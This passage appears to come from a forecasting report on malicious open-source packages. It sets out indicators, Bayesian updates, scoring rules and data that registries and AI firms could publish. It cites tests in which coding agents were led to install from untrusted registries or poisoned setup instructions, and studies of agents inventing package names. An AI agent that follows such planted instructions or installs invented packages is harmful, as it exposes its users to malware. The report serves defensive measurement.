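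| Malicious packages per 1,000 new PyPI projects | ReversingLabs' count divided by PyPI's | About 7 in 2025 | Below 3.5 or above 14 | More harmless projects lower it without making users safer |
| Share of new malicious packages undiscovered 60 days after upload | Registries' upload times and first public reports | 28% in Guo and colleagues' PyPI data | Below 15% or above 50% | The slowest cases enter the data years late |
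| Median time from upload to quarantine for hijacked packages | Registries' incident reports, then security firms | 2 to 3.7 hours in four well-known attacks | Below 1.5 or above 6 hours | Obscure packages rarely get a published timeline |
| Share of hallucinated names registered within six months, and share registered with malware | A repeat of Churilov's study | 1.1% (25 of 2,282) and 0.04% (1 of 2,282) | Above 2%, or at least 5 malicious names among 2,300 | Researchers reserve names too, and uninspected packages may hide malware |
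| Invented share of package mentions by agents with search | No regular source | Unmeasured; 3.6 to 5.0% without search | Below 0.5% or above 5% | The choice of questions can decide the result |
| Agents' catch rate for untrusted registries | A repeat of Bagmar and Saraf's tests | 27% (72 of 270 runs) | Below 10% or above 60% | The average ignores how many people use each agent |
| Agents' share of installs | None; pull requests are a stand-in | 17.8% of public pull requests | Below 15% or above 60% of installs | Many agents leave no mark, and a pull request is not an install |
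| Installers and update bots with a cooldown on by default | Release notes | Includes Dependabot (3 days) and pnpm (24 hours) | npm or pip joins them | Bugs and misspelled settings can switch it off |
| Campaigns with a confirmed AI-mediated compromise | The question's judge | 1 in 2026 | Four or more by 30 June 2027 | Better record-keeping raises it |

To scale OpenSSF's quarterly count, a forecaster divides Sonatype's 3,430 advisories for 2025 by the number of groups in OpenSSF's records for that year, then multiplies each later quarter's count by the result. The quarterly levels of 860 and 2,500 correspond to annual totals of about 3,430 and 10,000. The forecast gives about a 19% chance of a total below the first and about a 19% chance of one above the second.

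The share of malicious projects should count only confirmed malware, because a malware report may be wrong or repeat an earlier one. PyPI processed more than 2,000 reports in 2025. Dividing that figure by the number of new projects would give about 15 per 1,000, which is high enough to trigger a revision of the forecast even if nothing had changed.

No count of confirmed AI-mediated cases is low enough to justify lowering the forecast, because the forecast already gives a 33% chance of none in the whole year. If cases are equally likely at any time of year, the chance of four or more by the end of June is about 6%.

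The two model tests need to use the same questions and projects every time. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of them answered as if it did. A test full of such requests mostly measures whether a model corrects a user's mistake, and provides little evidence of how often the model invents package names itself.

Bagmar and Saraf's tests are easy to repeat because a fixed rule checks which packages an agent installed and where they came from. The 27% figure combines their three scenarios with an untrusted registry, which was at a local address, at an outside address or hidden in the dependency list. Individual results are much less certain, since six catches in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%.

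Weighting agents by use could also change the answer. Amplifying attributes 83% of the agent activity it can identify on public GitHub to Claude Code, though it counts some agents in different units. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Claude Code caught 36 of 90 untrusted registries (40%), but the rate was 100% with Opus 4.8 and zero with Haiku 4.5. Even a perfect catch rate would not change the forecast's total, because the total does not include an estimate for poisoned setup instructions. The indicator will become more useful once someone counts how often agents encounter such instructions.

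Optional cooldowns are spreading quickly, and by early September 2026 they had reached Deno, Bundler, npm, Yarn and several other tools, according to Nesbitt's *Package manager trends* (2026). Defaults matter more, because most people never change a setting. mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* lists a 24-hour delay as pnpm's default since version 11. If npm adopted a default delay that covered 60% of the installs that now take the newest version, and registries acted as quickly as before, exposure to a short-lived npm hijack would fall by 60%.

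A default can also fail without anyone noticing. In November, pnpm's developers fixed a bug that could make the installer skip its cooldown check (Nesbitt, 2026, *This Week in Package Management*). Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose owner had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so the setting delayed nothing. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error on an unknown setting, so this kind of mistake should become rarer in those tools.

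### Popular figures to avoid

- **Running totals.** Sonatype's 1,233,219 packages and AWS's 188,550 go up even in years when attacks decline.
- **Raw downloads.** Daily npm installs of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week in May 2026, according to Amplifying's *npm downloads*, and one automated system can cause such a jump.
- **Growth rates without dates.** GitHub's npm malware advisories rose by 69% in calendar 2025, but by only about 5% in the year to May 2026.
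- **Sonatype's "hallucination rate" of 27.76%.** This concerns recommended upgrades of dependencies, so it can't stand in for the rate of invented package names.

GitHub published more than 6,500 npm malware advisories in the year to May 2026, about 5% more than the roughly 6,200 it published the year before. It published 7,197 in calendar 2025. If the counts are comparable, GitHub published up to 700 fewer advisories in the first five months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. This supports giving the slower growth trend more weight in the forecast, although the data end before the surge in public records in summer 2026.

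### A worked update

Suppose somebody repeats Churilov's study in 2027 with 2,300 new hallucinated names and finds that attackers have registered six of them with malware within six months. The original study found one such name among 2,282.

A gamma distribution can express uncertainty about the rate of a rare event. The forecaster starts with a prior, which describes the uncertainty before any data. A gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and almost no weight on past observations acts like half an event seen in advance, so the estimate never falls to zero. Each study then adds its events to the numerator and its names to the denominator:

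- After the first study: (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2,282 = 0.07%
- After both: (0.5 + 1 + 6) ÷ (2,282 + 2,300) = 0.16%

The 95% range moves from 0.005–0.20% to 0.07–0.30%. Under the model as it stood before the second study, the chance of six or more malicious names was only about 3.5%, so the result is surprising enough to justify a revision.

The central forecast for slopsquatting was 120 compromises a year, which came from applying the raw rate of 0.04% to about 6,600 names and assuming 20 installs per malicious package. The gamma estimate of 0.07% raises the forecast to about 170, and the new rate raises it to about 430. With the new rate, the central total for all three measured routes rises from about 1,400 to 1,700.

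The high estimate changes far more. It is based on 40 installs for each of the 205,474 names from 2024, and the new rate would raise it from about 10,800 to 26,900 compromises. Those names come mostly from older, more error-prone models, so a forecaster should compile a newer list before relying on the higher figure.

The update barely affects the forecast of Sonatype's advisories, because it adds about 13 malicious registrations a year to a median of 5,800 advisories. It doesn't show how many people install each package or prove that attackers got the names from a model. It also gives the judge no case to count until somebody documents a victim.

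Before accepting the new rate, the forecaster should check that the studies are comparable. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the 25 registered packages. If the second study inspected everything it found, part of the rise from one to six may come from more thorough inspection. The six packages may also belong to one attacker. If so, counting them as one event gives 2.5 ÷ 4,582, or 0.05%, which is the better estimate of how often attackers strike, but not of how many packages they publish.

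Adding the studies together also assumes the rate stayed the same. If it did, the second study would include at least six of the seven cases about 6% of the time, so a real increase is plausible but unproven. A forecaster who thinks the rate rose can halve the first study's weight, which gives an estimate of 0.20%.

### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should keep the 31 December 2026 version unchanged and score later updates separately. Otherwise, a revision made in November 2027 will make the original look more accurate than it was.

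The forecast of Sonatype's total should be judged by the interval score, which rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses. For an 80% range, the score is the range's width plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside it, and lower scores are better. The calculation uses natural logarithms because errors in this forecast are ratios.

| 80% range for 2027 | Score if the total is 3,430 | If it is 8,000 | If it is 16,000 |
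|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 2,600 to 13,400 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.41 |
| Before allowing for sudden shifts: 3,100 to 11,300 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 4.77 |
| No change, give or take a factor of two: 1,715 to 6,860 | 1.39 | 2.92 | 9.86 |

The simple forecast in the bottom row is a benchmark. If it beats the full method for several years, the extra work is not improving the forecast.

The latency question has a yes-or-no answer, so the Brier score suits it. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance of a median under three hours would score 0.36 if the answer was yes and 0.16 if it was no. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

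For confirmed campaigns, the forecaster can score the forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual count, with lower scores being better. If the count is zero, the negative binomial scores 1.10 and a Poisson with the same mean scores 2.00. If the count is two, the Poisson does better, scoring 1.31 to the negative binomial's 1.91.

Nobody will be able to score the estimate of 1,400 compromised machines, because nobody counts such machines. Three outcomes are also too few to separate skill from luck, so it would help to write down an 80% range for each of the ten indicators. If the ranges are well calibrated, about eight should contain the result, and five or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time if the indicators were independent. Because the indicators are not independent, a poor result in one year is a reason to check the method before discarding it.

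### When a source changes or stops

When a firm changes its method, the forecaster needs a period in which both methods cover the same data. If the new method finds 1,200 cases where the old one found 1,000, dividing later counts by 1.2 makes them comparable with the old counts. This works only while the ratio between the two methods' counts stays about the same.

Shares of downloads can remain accurate when errors in recording make the totals unreliable. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a bug made PyPI's recorded downloads before 26 July 2018 about ten times too low, but proportions such as the split between Python 2 and Python 3 remained accurate. A chart of total downloads across that date would have shown a false tenfold rise.

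Forecasters can also correct a series by filtering records by origin. GitHub uses the source field in OpenSSF's records to avoid reimporting its own advisories, and forecasters can use the same field to hold the set of contributors constant. GitHub also limits how many advisories one import may create. If a batch exceeds the limit, the import stops and publishes nothing until staff intervene, so the count of new advisories could at first be low during a huge wave of malware.

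If Sonatype stops publishing its annual total, the 2027 question may be void, depending on its rules. A forecaster who still needs an estimate can use another firm's growth rate, but not its count. Applying GitHub's 4.2-fold growth to Sonatype's earlier average would have overestimated Sonatype's 2025 total by about 15%, which is tolerable if the forecaster also widens the range.

### Data worth publishing

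The most valuable missing record is whether an agent ran the install. Software can often detect this already. For example, *detect_agent*, a small Python library, recognises when Cursor, Claude Code or another supported agent is running a program. Installers could add the result to the information they send to registries, which *pre-PEP* proposes to standardise. *pre-PEP* also criticises an existing mechanism for not letting users opt out of data collection entirely, so an agent field would probably need an opt-out.

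Researchers could use this one field to estimate agents' risk relative to people's directly. If agents made 20% of LiteLLM's ordinary installs but 30% of the downloads of a malicious version, their risk per install would be (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or about 1.7, times people's. Registries could publish both percentages without identifying any user.

Registries could also release:

- the times of upload, first report and quarantine for every malicious package;
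- downloads of each malicious version, with known scanners and mirrors counted separately;
- the share of installs that use a cooldown or block install scripts.

AI companies have records of what their agents do, at least where users let them keep the data. They could publish how many install commands their agents run each month and what share fail because the package does not exist. That share would measure hallucination in ordinary work, including by agents that search. The companies could also check old install logs against new malware advisories to count the malicious packages agents had installed, and count refused installs to show how many they had avoided.

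Incident responders could add three facts to their reports: which program started the installation, whether anyone had asked for that package or update, and how many machines ran the code. GitGuardian's account of the LiteLLM infection included the first two.
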